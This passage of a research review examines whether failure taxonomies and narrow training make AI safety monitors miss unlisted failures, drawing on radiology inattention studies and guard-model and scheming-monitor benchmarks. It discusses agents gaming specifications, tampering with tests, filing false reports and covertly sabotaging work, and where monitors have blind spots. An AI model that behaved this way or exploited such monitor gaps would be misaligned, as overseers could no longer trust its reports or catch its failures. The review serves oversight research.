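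Even the ad hoc reviewers had the names of the fault types, so the experiment compares ways of using a taxonomy and cannot show that naming failure types is useless for people. Reviewers benefited from a concrete procedure for a few fault types but not from general questions about all of them. This is a reason to doubt that a longer list of headings will help a monitor much unless it comes with a way to check each one.

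According to Porter's summary of the research on a University of Maryland page, scenario reviewers found more of the faults they were looking for and were "no less effective at detecting other defects". The blindness hypothesis predicts instead that reviewers following a narrow procedure would miss more of the faults it didn't target.

This is the best human evidence against the hypothesis, but the other faults still belonged to the taxonomy every reviewer had received, so they are more like listed failures assigned to someone else than unlisted ones. Detection also had limited room to fall, since professional ad hoc teams found only about a quarter of the faults. And neither the team detection rates nor the experiment's other three measures accounted for false alarms, so we can't tell whether the scenario teams also reported more things that weren't faults.

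### Radiologists and the unexpected

People concentrating on one task often miss something unexpected in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews the medical experiments. In the most famous one, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules. The last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, as did all 25 participants without medical training. Eye tracking showed that more than half of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it.

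Later experiments gave similar results. When another group put a chest X-ray with a hidden gorilla's head in an online survey, only 34 of 699 anesthesiologists and residents reported the gorilla, and more experienced doctors did no better than others.

*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether radiologists miss unexpected abnormalities that matter medically, unlike a gorilla, which they may be right to ignore. Fifty radiologists looked for lung nodules in seven chest scans, the last of which also showed a 9.1 cm breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. 66% of them failed to report the mass, and 30% failed to report the lymph nodes. In a follow-up study, 30 radiologists searched for a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3% missed the mass and 10% the lymph nodes.

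According to Hults and colleagues, participants in the follow-up had a list of things they might see, so they knew to look for a breast mass. The comparison therefore shows how much detection can depend on whether a serious problem is on the list, but not that having a list is worse than having none, because neither group did an open-ended search for problems.

Two other studies in the review come closer to a comparison with free search. In one, neuroradiologists missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients during routine readings of brain scans. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. Naming the failure raised detection from 65% to about 93%, much as it did for Park's omissions. But all 60 patients had lesions, so we can't tell from this study how many false alarms the instruction might have caused.

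In the other study, surgeons and surgical residents watched a video of an operation in which a swab lay near the edge of the picture and a suture near the center. Some counted the movements of two instruments, while the rest simply watched. Only 8% of those counting noticed the swab, compared with 47% of those watching freely. About 90% of both groups noticed the suture. So counting made people much more likely to miss the object at the edge, but made almost no difference at the center. Counting movements is very different from checking a list of failures, but this study has the most useful control group of the radiology and surgery experiments.

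Williams and another group of colleagues found a contrary result when they told radiologists that the patients whose abdominal scans they were reading were either liver donors or kidney donors. The radiologists searched the named organ more thoroughly but did not find a significantly larger share of its abnormalities than of the other organ's. One likely reason is that radiologists are trained to report incidental findings, so they wouldn't take a mention of the liver as an instruction to ignore the kidneys. Monitors may likewise respond quite differently to the prompt "pay particular attention to these failures" than to "decide whether any of these failures occurred".

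Hults and colleagues are cautious about much of this literature because many of the studies contain several surprises, and people who notice one may start looking for more. They also point out that a doctor can miss something for many reasons besides inattentional blindness, such as because it is rare or because the doctor stopped searching after the first finding. The reason makes no difference to the patient, but it matters when choosing a remedy, because experience and careful staff selection may help with rare but expected findings and do little for truly unexpected ones.

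Similarity seems to matter too. In laboratory studies, people who tracked black shapes and ignored white ones noticed an unexpected dark gray shape more often than a light gray one, and the reverse held when they tracked white shapes. If monitors behave at all like this, a monitor looking for test tampering has a fair chance of noticing the migration agent's false report, because both involve misleading evidence that the work is sound. The same monitor would be more likely to miss an agent that signed the company up for an expensive subscription.

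### How far people are a guide to language models

People and models find some of the same errors hard. Park and colleagues also showed their chains to 800 people, one chain each, and asked them the generic question. People flagged 39% of the omissions, 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the hallucinations, and wrongly flagged 16% of the clean chains. Omissions were also the hardest errors for the judge with the generic prompt and for six vision-language models. But none of the 800 people received the taxonomy, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a list changes human and model judgments in the same way.

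People and language models may miss things for very different reasons. A radiologist has limited visual attention, and the instruction to find nodules directs much of it. A language model receives the whole transcript whatever its instructions are. It may still give a relevant passage little weight, but the gorilla experiments are only weak evidence that it will. The fault-tree experiments seem a better guide because they concern which possibilities come to mind and how people sort them, and a monitor that writes out its reasoning also has to think of possibilities and sort them. Even so, a model that can recall a great many kinds of failure might have less trouble thinking of possibilities than a mechanic does.

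Monitors could do worse than people at catching a new kind of failure after the first encounter. A radiologist who has found one gorilla in a scan will look out for another, which is why researchers can usually get only one clean trial from each participant. A monitor with a fixed prompt and no memory of earlier cases is no more likely to catch the thousandth false report than the first, unless someone has noticed one and changed the prompt.

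Often, a person reading the monitor's rationales will have to catch what the taxonomy leaves out, and the omission results suggest that this is hard. A rationale that correctly rules out three listed failures contains no false statement, so the reader has to notice that a failure is missing from the list. Park's participants missed most of the omissions, and people who missed a planted error of any type trusted the reasoning almost as much as people who had read a clean chain (3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale). Confident wording also made participants less likely to report errors. They were crowdworkers judging moral scenarios, and a trained auditor should do better, especially one who reads the agent's transcript before the monitor's explanation of it.

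## Does training on listed failures weaken detection of unlisted ones?

A guard model's prompt is easy to change, but the model also depends on its training examples, which usually cover only the failures its developers listed. Several studies have tested monitors on kinds of failure absent from the monitors' training data. Nearly all of these studies trained the monitors on labels without rationales, so they test the effect of narrow training data, not of requiring a monitor's reasoning to follow a list.

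### Training without specification gaming

AutoMonitor-Bench, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, has 3,010 test cases in 1,505 pairs, each with a bad response and a good response to the same task. The bad responses fall into three categories: safety and permission violations, such as insecure code; sycophancy, such as switching from a right answer to a wrong one because of a hint in the prompt; and specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task or test while defeating its purpose. In one specification gaming case, a model asked for academic references makes some up after reading in the prompt that the checker doesn't verify them.

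Yang and colleagues first tested their 22 untuned models with both the direct yes-or-no prompt and the evidence-based one. Under the evidence-based prompt, a monitor has to provide a category and a description as well as quotes. The prompt includes "Safety Issue" and "Gaming" as example categories but no fixed list. The table shows overall results for four of the monitors.

| Monitor | Missed, direct | Missed, evidence | False alarms, direct | False alarms, evidence |
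|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

Only Qwen3-14B improved on both measures. The other three caught more misbehavior but also flagged more good responses. GPT-4o mini could have done about as well by keeping its verdicts from the direct prompt and flagging 26% of the remaining cases at random, which would have given it a 50% false-alarm rate and a 26% miss rate.

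For the training experiment, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on up to 153,581 labelled samples. The full set covers safety violations and sycophancy but contains no specification gaming, which makes gaming a held-out category. They also trained separate versions on parts of the data. These are some of the results on code:

| Training data | Safety violations missed | False alarms | Gaming missed | False alarms |
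|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 59% | 29% | 49% | 35% |
| Safety violations in code | 0% | 3% | 86% | 6% |
| Sycophancy in question answering | 21% | 67% | 7% | 89% |
| Full set | 0% | 2% | 70% | 7% |

Training a monitor on safety violations in code eliminated its misses in that category but raised its miss rate on gaming from 49% to 86%. Even training on the full set raised it to 70%. Yang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning generalizes poorly to gaming, and they found the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter model.

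However, the trained monitors also raised far fewer false alarms, so they may just have become less likely to flag anything. Suppose we take the monitor trained on the full set and randomly flag 30% of the gaming-test cases it passed. Its false alarm rate would rise from 7% to 35% and its miss rate would fall from 70% to 49%, the same rates as the base model. Lowering the monitor's threshold should work better than flagging at random, so training on the full set probably made it better at telling gaming from honest work. The same calculation for the larger model gives a miss rate of 42%, compared with 43% for its base model.

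The results on gaming in question answering support the same conclusion. After training on the full set, the smaller model missed 35% of these cases instead of 33%, but its false alarm rate fell from 11% to 2%.

The version trained only on safety violations in code may have lost some real detection ability. If it also flagged code at random until its false alarm rate matched the base model's, its miss rate would fall only to 60%, though a lower threshold might bring it down to the base model's miss rate. The version trained on sycophancy in question answering seems to catch nearly all gaming, but it also flags 89% of the honest code.

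The higher miss rate matters in practice even if a lower threshold would fix it. A developer who can test only on listed failures would see a monitor that misses 0% of insecure code with 2% false alarms. They would have no reason to lower the threshold, and would deploy a monitor that misses 70% of gaming in code.

### Guard models and the models they came from

*Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) compares five guard models with corresponding general-purpose models on two datasets. Aegis covers general harms similar to those the guard models had trained on. FinancialRisk has 2,333 test questions covering eight risks, such as financial misconduct and disclosure of confidential information. The table gives each model's recall.

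| Guard model | Aegis: guard | Aegis: general model | Finance: guard | Finance: general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 67% | 98% | 58% | 98% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 66% | 90% | 55% | 83% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 82% | 92% | 48% | 72% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 81% | 90% | 63% | 79% |
| Granite-Guardian-8B | 90% | 82% | 74% | 80% |

On the financial questions, every guard model had lower recall than its general-purpose counterpart. Liu, Baldini and colleagues suggest that guard models overfit to the policies they trained on. But Llama-Guard-3-8B's recall was 28 points lower than its counterpart's on finance and 24 points lower on Aegis, so unfamiliar risks don't explain most of its deficit. It flags less than its counterpart, but a larger share of its flags are correct (93% precision on Aegis, compared with 77%).

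Granite-Guardian-8B is better evidence of overfitting. Its recall is 8 points higher than its counterpart's on Aegis and 6 points lower on finance, where the two models have almost the same precision. ShieldGemma-9B also has lower recall and precision than its counterpart on finance. But the guard models and general models used different prompt formats, so training data may not explain the whole difference.

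In a more controlled experiment, Liu, Baldini and colleagues fine-tuned two small general-purpose models on 24,096 labelled Aegis prompts. The table shows counts per 100 risky questions in the finance test, calculated from their reported precision and recall. It also includes their remedy, Augmented Policy Training (APT).

| Model | Risky questions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, untuned | 98 | 160 |
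| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary fine-tuning | 55 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, APT | 78 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, untuned | 72 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ordinary fine-tuning | 61 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, APT | 81 | 20 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the Llama model a more useful classifier on finance overall, raising its F1 from 0.54 to 0.71, but its recall (the share of risky questions it caught) fell from 98% to 55%. The untuned model had such high recall because it also flagged most harmless questions. Gemma was already a decent classifier before fine-tuning, which lowered its F1 from 0.81 to 0.75.

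The fine-tuned Llama model missed most of the risks that were least like its training data. It missed 92% of violations of financial impartiality, but only 10% of questions that risked embarrassing headlines on social media, which overlap with general harms.

Fine-tuning hurt category naming much more than detection. On finance, F1 for choosing the right category fell from 0.19 to 0.02 for Llama and to 0.01 for Gemma, even though the prompt defined all eight financial risks. The models had apparently learned to judge questions without using those definitions.

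*LPG* (2026) similarly finds that guard models tied to fixed taxonomies get much worse under new policies. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), an image classifier fine-tuned on the most permissive of five policies labeled everything safe under the other four. Reinforcement learning made the models less dependent on their training policy but did not solve the problem.

### Teaching a monitor to read its list

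Augmented Policy Training tries to make the model use the policy in its prompt by varying that policy across training examples in two ways.

- **Category deletion** removes between one and five random categories from the policy. If an example is unsafe, at least one category that it violates stays on the list, so the example remains unsafe.
- **Guideline editing** uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to change the policy so that a safe example becomes unsafe. It may rewrite an existing definition or add a new category.

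For instance, the original dataset labels a request for "perverse words to call someone" as safe. Claude adds a rule to the harassment category against providing lists of insults, which changes the label to unsafe. For a question about whether people may eat any animal, it adds a new category on the ethical treatment of animals. Examples too harmless for any sensible rule to prohibit keep their safe label.

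The final training set contains the 24,096 original examples and one altered version of each. Trained on this set, the Llama model caught 78 of every 100 risky financial questions with 9 false alarms, and its F1 on Aegis was the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. A control that duplicated the original examples did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, so the extra volume of data doesn't explain the gain. Recall was 64% with deletion alone and 100% with editing alone, but half of the flags with editing alone were wrong, perhaps because every altered policy was paired with an "unsafe" verdict.

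The method did less for Gemma. Its F1 on finance was 0.80, about the same as before training. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests that includes both familiar and new categories, its recall fell from 74% before training to 57% after, lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Liu, Baldini and colleagues also tested the Llama model on medical harms and on harms drawn from laws and company policies. With APT, recall was 99% on the medical set and 77% on the legal and policy set, compared with 94% and 60% with ordinary fine-tuning. The untuned model scored 95% and 90%, but neither set contains harmless requests, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%.

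Related projects also vary the policies used in training. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) pairs the same image with one policy that prohibits it and another that allows it. *UniGuard* (2026) adds written policies to a guard model's training data, which raised the model's score from 65 to 70 on a test from the same domain but barely helped on two other tests.

All of the tests by Liu, Baldini and colleagues put the relevant policy in the prompt. The financial risks were missing from the training data but present on the list the model read, so the experiments show whether a monitor can apply a new list and not whether it notices what the list omits. (*ProGuard* (2025) tests the latter by removing half of the categories.)

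Augmented Policy Training could even make failures that no rule covers harder to catch, because it would reward the model for treating "no category matches" as "safe". Guideline editing produced 7,752 pairs in which the same request is safe under the original policy and unsafe once a suitable rule is added. A model that learns this contrast well will flag only what the rules cover. In the migration example, such a monitor might reliably pass the coding agent's false report until someone added a rule against false reports. Nobody appears to have tested this.

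### Cases where training transfers

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) got better results from fine-tuning. They combined eleven public datasets of reward hacking, which they define as satisfying an evaluation signal without doing the intended task, much like specification gaming. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a transcript contained reward hacking. They did this six times, each time holding out a different one of six sources for testing.

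| Source left out | AUROC, base | AUROC, fine-tuned | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | 0.969 | 0.999 | 76.0% | 96.7% |
| Jozdien | 0.745 | 0.984 | 69.1% | 90.0% |
| Matonski | 0.977 | 0.982 | 93.0% | 82.7% |
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 | 88.5% | 89.3% |
| TRACE | 0.716 | 0.742 | 57.6% | 56.7% |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 | 76.7% | 63.1% |

The average AUROC over three training runs rose on five of the six sources, but accuracy at a fixed threshold rose on only three. On Matonski and TRACE, the fine-tuned model ranked hacks above clean transcripts slightly better than before, but it made more mistakes because the threshold no longer suited it. *RH-Detect* looks more encouraging than AutoMonitor-Bench partly because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, while AutoMonitor-Bench reports the monitors' actual verdicts.

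The two studies also held out different things. Quan and colleagues held out one data source at a time, but most kinds of hack appear in more than one source. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) similarly tested a guard model for web agents on new domains, where it scored 90.8%, compared with about 93% on the domains it was trained on. New data or a new website is a much easier test than a new type of failure.

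Two of the sources in *RH-Detect* are close to held-out categories. Countdown-Code contains the only examples of reward tampering, in which a model rewrites the code that checks its answer, and MALT contains the only examples labelled as deception. Fine-tuning without these sources still improved AUROC on both. But other sources include examples of agents modifying tests, which is very similar to rewriting a checker, so the training data may have covered reward tampering under a different label.

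*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a more direct test. Its small guard model reads no policy and labels prompts as safe or unsafe. The researchers removed every training example on four randomly chosen topics and retrained the model. F1 barely changed for violence, fraud and disinformation, but fell from 87% to 62% for copyright violations. The remaining data still covered the related topics of hate speech, cyberattacks and another kind of misinformation, but probably nothing as closely related to copyright.

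A monitor may well catch an unlisted failure that resembles one it trained on, much as people are more likely to notice an unexpected object that resembles what they are watching.

Similarity between categories only partly explains the drops. School of Reward Hacks, a set of short tasks that state a metric the model can exploit, had by far the largest drop, even though its two kinds of hack also appear in other sources. Changing the format caused an even larger drop. A model trained on multiple-choice questions about reward hacking scored 0.999 on more such questions but 0.492, no better than guessing, on free-form transcripts, where the base model had scored 0.783.

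Quan and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the School of Reward Hacks split. The model reasoned freely before giving a probability and was rewarded only for the accuracy of that probability. AUROC rose slightly, from 0.862 to 0.879, but the gain came from a single run and was not statistically significant. This experiment did not test whether training on written rationales would help with unlisted failures.

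### How common must unlisted failures be to cancel the gain?

If training helps with listed failures and hurts with unlisted ones, the total number of misses depends on how common each kind is. Let G be the fall in the miss rate on listed failures, L the rise in the miss rate on unlisted failures, and u the share of all failures that are unlisted. Training prevents (1 − u) × G misses per failure and adds u × L. The two are equal when

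u = G / (G + L)

Below this break-even share, training reduces the total number of misses. Above it, training increases the total.

The table applies this to Yang and colleagues' results, with safety violations in code as the listed failures and gaming in code as the unlisted ones. Each gain or loss is the change from the base model to the trained model on the same test cases.

| Model and training data | Gain on listed failures | Loss on unlisted failures | Break-even share |
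|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, safety violations in code | 59 points | 37 points | 61% |
| Qwen3-4B, full set | 59 points | 21 points | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B, safety violations in code | 15 points | 47 points | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B, full set | 14 points | 35 points | 29% |

Training the smaller model on the full set reduces total misses unless almost three quarters of failures are unlisted. For the larger model, the threshold is only 29%, mainly because the base model already caught 85% of the insecure code, which left training less to add. If this holds more generally, narrow training is a worse tradeoff for strong monitors than for weak ones.

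The formula weights all misses equally. If missing an unlisted failure is c times as bad as missing a listed one, perhaps because no other safeguard covers it, the break-even share becomes G / (G + cL). With c = 5, the 61% in the first row falls to 24%.

It also leaves out false alarms, which fell sharply in all four cases. A developer could lower the threshold and accept some more false alarms, which might remove the loss on gaming for the models trained on the full set. The break-even shares therefore apply to these monitors at their default thresholds, not to training on a list in general.

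To use the formula, a developer also needs an estimate of u. The monitor's alerts can't provide one because they leave out the failures it misses. People would have to read a random sample of transcripts without a prepared list, much as Cemri and colleagues' experts did when they built MAST, and count the failures that the monitor's taxonomy doesn't cover.

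## Does teaching the reasoning as well as the labels help with unlisted failures?

Most of the monitors that did badly on unfamiliar failures were trained on labels alone. Adding rationales, which explain each label, could help a monitor catch unlisted failures. For example, if it learns why a made-up reference is a failure, it may also recognize a made-up verification report. But rationales could make unlisted failures harder to catch if they teach the monitor to go through a list and stop.

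Researchers could find out which happens by training three monitors on the same transcripts: one on labels alone, one on labels with free-form rationales, and one on labels with rationales structured by a taxonomy. They would then test all three, at equal false-alarm rates, on a failure category missing from both the training data and the prompt. Nobody appears to have published this experiment, or even a clean comparison of taxonomy-structured and free-form rationales on the same data. Several studies come close to parts of the experiment.

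### Deliberative monitors

In *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection* (2026), Sinha, Naik and colleagues trained small monitors to detect scheming, in which an agent deceives people while pursuing unauthorized goals. The monitors receive the agent's commands, file edits and final report, but not its chain of thought.

The training data came from five datasets of scheming and sabotage, with up to 8,700 labelled transcripts. A teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each transcript and a specification of scheming, then wrote several rationales, each ending in a suspicion score. If a score contradicted the label, the teacher tried again with guidance based on the label. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged whether each rationale cited real evidence, considered both sides, followed the scoring rubric and was internally consistent. The researchers kept the best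 rationale for each transcript if it was good enough and discarded the rest.

The students learned to reproduce these rationales and scores. Their prompt contained a short instruction and the transcript but not the specification, so they had to learn the specification's content from the rationales. Some students then had a round of reinforcement learning.

Every rationale lists specific actions and inconsistencies, gives the most innocent explanation of them, gives an explanation in which the agent is misaligned, and weighs the two. This structure is meant to keep the monitor from settling on an answer too early. It is fixed, but its parts are steps in an argument rather than categories of failure.

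That difference could matter for the coding agent that falsely reported a database check. The monitor would start by looking for inconsistencies, and a reported check that doesn't appear in the log is one, whether or not a category covers it. But the monitor then has to name an unauthorized objective that the behavior could serve, and an agent that merely skipped a tedious step may not have one. The specification also gives its highest scores to agents that both pursue such an objective and hide it. A careless false report might therefore get a low score even if the monitor notices it.

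The main measure was the area under the ROC curve at false-alarm rates up to 20%. On average over six unfamiliar datasets, the trained Qwen3.5-27B scored higher than three cheap prompted models and its teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stronger prompted models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored higher still but cost 16 to 34 times as much to run.

Learning from the rationales produced most of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added a little. Performance also rose with model size and the amount of data, though with diminishing returns between 204 and 8,688 examples. The researchers then varied the data mixture, starting with synthetic transcripts of scheming in business software work and adding other sources one at a time. The largest gains came from sources covering covert sabotage of code and computer systems, which were least like the original transcripts. Some additions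 didn't help. The rationale format was the same throughout, so varied examples still helped even with a good format.

None of these comparisons removes the rationales while keeping the labels, or replaces the four-part format with a checklist or free-form reasoning. So we can't tell how much of the gain came from the reasoning and how much from seeing thousands of labelled transcripts.

Two of the six test datasets cover sabotage of machine-learning research, and the other four cover a personal assistant, cloud infrastructure, computer use and office tools. These settings are new, but the failures were listed, because the specification describes an agent secretly working on a harmful side task.

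### One broad definition instead of a list

Two of the training datasets came from an earlier paper, *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026). Its "constitution" is a written description of the behavior to detect, which language models use to generate example transcripts. Other developers have used constitutions that list many kinds of threat, but this one gives a single broad definition of scheming.

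Storf and colleagues generated 2,000 synthetic transcripts and used them to choose prompts for monitors. They tried 15 prompts on each of three frontier models, then tested the best ones on 7,500 transcripts of agents working in real software environments. On a scale where guessing scores 0.1 and a perfect monitor scores 1, the best monitor chosen using one half of the synthetic data scored 0.853, and the best chosen using the other half scored 0.866.

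The researchers checked by hand that every harmful side task in the test fell under their definition, so these failures were also listed. Four of the six datasets in the deliberative-monitor study use the same environments. Storf and colleagues also tuned a monitor on transcripts from the test environments themselves, and it scored 0.81, no better than the ones tuned on synthetic data, so unfamiliar settings apparently did little to lower these monitors' scores.

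More elaborate tuning mostly failed to help. When people revised the best prompts to fix particular mistakes, they introduced new ones elsewhere, much as Park's judge got worse at finding contradictions when its prompt emphasized omissions. In a trial with the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, choosing the best of 15 prompts raised the score by 0.19, and fine-tuning did not significantly improve on that. A better prompt might also have produced some of the improvement that the deliberative monitors got from rationales.

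Storf and colleagues also point out that data filtering can preserve a monitor's blind spots. If the filter looks for the same signs as the monitor, it will discard the examples that neither can recognize, and nobody will notice the gap. They therefore gave their filter the instructions the agent had received, so that it only had to confirm that the agent had followed them. Filters that grade rationales against a taxonomy or rubric lack this protection. If a teacher's rationale describes a real problem outside the specification, the filter might give it a lower score and exclude it from the student's training data.

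### Applying a policy that the monitor has never seen

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, ran one of the cleanest comparisons of rationales with labels alone. They fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same dataset, WildGuardMix, with and without rationales. The teacher model that wrote the rationales was given the correct label and the dataset's taxonomy each time.

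They also tested the models on two sets of custom policies. DynaGuard includes bans on financial and tax advice. CoSA has policies that can contradict what the model learned in training, for instance by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Training | Standard safety tests | DynaGuard | CoSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 74.6 | 82.2 |
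| Labels only | 83.2 | 87.1 | 81.8 |
| Labels and one-sentence rationales | 84.1 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| Labels and full rationales | 84.1 | 87.6 | 88.2 |

Training on rationales made little difference on the standard tests or DynaGuard, but added more than six points on CoSA. One-sentence rationales worked as well as full ones, which averaged 15 sentences, except on CoSA, where the short ones gave less than a third of the gain. Reasoning at length seems to help most when a monitor has to set aside the rules it trained on and apply different ones.

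This is good evidence that teaching a monitor to reason can make it less dependent on its training taxonomy. But the prompt included the new policy, so the failures were still listed. The study also varied the length of the rationales, but not whether they followed a taxonomy.

In *RSafe*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) present their guard model as a defense against emerging categories of harm. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 examples with reinforcement learning. The prompt listed 18 categories and told the model to reason step by step, and the reward depended on the format and the verdict. They supplied no rationales, so the model could reason about the list in any way.

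On Zheng and colleagues' six main tests, F1 averaged 82% for the full RSafe model and 71% for a version without the reasoning, but nearly all of the datasets in that comparison are variations on familiar harms. To test unfamiliar harms, they used WildGuardTest, whose taxonomy differs from RSafe's. RSafe scored 77.2% with its own taxonomy in the prompt, the same as Llama Guard 3, which doesn't reason. It scored 82.3% with WildGuardTest's taxonomy in the prompt, so the choice of taxonomy still mattered even with reasoning. Zheng and colleagues didn't run the version without reasoning on this test, so the result can't show whether reasoning helped with the unfamiliar harms.

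The researchers also did not strictly exclude any category from training. They discuss two prompts, one about privacy and one about misinformation, and describe both categories as missing from RSafe's list, but the default prompt they print includes both. In one example, a user asks for quotes denying climate change, supposedly for a fictional study. RSafe passes the request, and the rationale it gives is that none of the specified categories applies.

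If monitors treat "no category matches" as "safe", their rationales for missed unlisted failures should end this way. But misinformation was on the list, so RSafe misjudged a listed failure. Finding that sentence in a monitor's rationales is therefore not enough to show that its taxonomy caused the miss. The other example shows the opposite risk. The model's list included a category for private information about individuals, and the model flagged a question about Superman's home address. The benchmark counts this as correct, but the model seems to have stretched the category to cover a harmless question.

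Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on users knowing which harms they want to guard against.

### Rationales that explain each policy

Of these studies, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, come closest to comparing taxonomy-structured reasoning with a less structured alternative. They trained guard models on 19 taxonomies with 167 policies in total and varied which policies appeared in the prompt. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the full version on 1,383 rationales written by a teacher that was given the right answer and explained each example policy by policy. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for naming the right category as well as for reaching the right verdict. A simpler version was trained with the same varied prompts, but without the policy-by-policy rationales or the reward for naming the category.

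The table shows percent accuracy on four datasets whose taxonomies were new to the guard models. It includes a model that Li and colleagues trained on the same data using RSafe's method and one fixed list.

| Training | Qwen2.5: verdict | Qwen2.5: category | Qwen3: verdict | Qwen3: category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 54.5 | 92.7 | 76.5 |
| RSafe's method, fixed list | 91.6 | 25.2 | 91.8 | 18.5 |
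| Varied lists, verdict reward only | 92.8 | 74.1 | 93.0 | 72.2 |
| Full GSPR | 92.8 | 79.7 | 93.1 | 79.9 |

Explaining each policy and rewarding models for choosing the right category improved their naming of categories by six to eight points but barely changed detection. Training on one fixed list left the models far worse at naming categories than before training, but only about one point worse at detection than models trained on varied lists. With the newer Qwen3 model, even the full method improved detection by less than half a point, because the model was already good at it before training.

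The full version also stopped explaining each policy. The Qwen2.5 model averaged 291 words per answer after learning from the teacher's rationales, but only 34 after reinforcement learning, too few to discuss a dozen policies. Its accuracy on the new taxonomies still rose from 90.2% to 92.8%, so on these tests it evidently didn't need to go through the whole list to reach the right verdict.

These results can't establish that the same holds for unlisted failures, because every test prompt supplied the new taxonomy. If it does hold, structured rationales would be a harmless way to get better category names. The comparison also changes both the rationales and the reward. When Li and colleagues varied the list during training, they always kept the correct category on it. They added an "others" category to some prompts to encourage more independent reasoning, but the overall scores don't show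 whether it did.

### What happens without the rationales

In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) describe a guard model that Roblox, an online games platform, trained on 384,000 examples. Many of the examples included rationales that a teacher model wrote using each dataset's own taxonomy. After retraining the guard model without the rationales, they conclude that chain of thought is critical for generalizing to unfamiliar data. Their F1 scores on data from outside the training sources support this less clearly.

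| Test | With rationales | Without rationales |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 85.7 | 81.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.3 | 67.0 |
| Toxic Chat | 79.1 | 78.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| SafeRLHF | 69.9 | 71.0 |
| XSTest | 86.4 | 87.6 |

Removing the rationales lowered scores by one point on average, though scores on two tests rose. On six tests related to the public training datasets, the drop was 1.8 points, so the rationales helped slightly more with familiar data. On Roblox's own benchmark, the model scored 79.6% with rationales and 82.3% without. That benchmark covers 23 categories, including some that most taxonomies lack, such as directing users to other platforms.

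A second experiment, which removed the synthetic training data, bears more directly on missing categories. Roblox had generated this data from its own policies, and it made up much of the training set. The model still had about 210,000 public examples, roughly 150,000 with rationales, but few if any covered the categories specific to Roblox. Its score on the Roblox benchmark fell from 79.6% to 20.3%, even though the prompt contained the taxonomy. GPT-4o scored 66.3% with no special training.

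Training on rationales for familiar harms didn't enable this model to apply unfamiliar rules. Some of the drop may reflect more general damage, since the same model lost 21 points on OpenAI Moderation and couldn't produce valid answers on HarmBench. Even so, leaving out examples reduced performance far more than leaving out rationales. Neither experiment compares different kinds of rationale.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) questions whether guard models benefit from rationales even on familiar harms. Na trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner's data, once with the rationales and once with only the labels. Average F1 was 81.35% with rationales and 81.42% without. GuardReasoner's developers had reported a gain of more than 16 points, but they measured it against a weak control. Na also trained LeanGuard, a much smaller model that reads the text once and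 outputs a verdict directly. It scored 82.9% with about a hundredth of the computing power.

Na argues that the reasoning merely justifies a verdict the model has already reached. When Na had a reasoning guard write its rationale several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed for only 5% of inputs. This is weak evidence on its own, because reasoning that did determine the verdict could also reach the same one each time. As stronger evidence, Na could read the verdict from the model's internal state about as confidently near the start of the rationale as at the end.

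LeanGuard's tests include no held-out category, and Na suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. Na expects reasoning to help when a monitor must combine rules, follow a multi-step policy or look something up. This would explain why Sreedhar and colleagues found a gain on CoSA and almost none on standard tests. Monitoring an agent is often that kind of task too. In the migration example, a monitor has to compare a sentence at the end of the transcript with the commands before it to catch the false report. LeanGuard would also need retraining for each new rule, since it doesn't read a policy.

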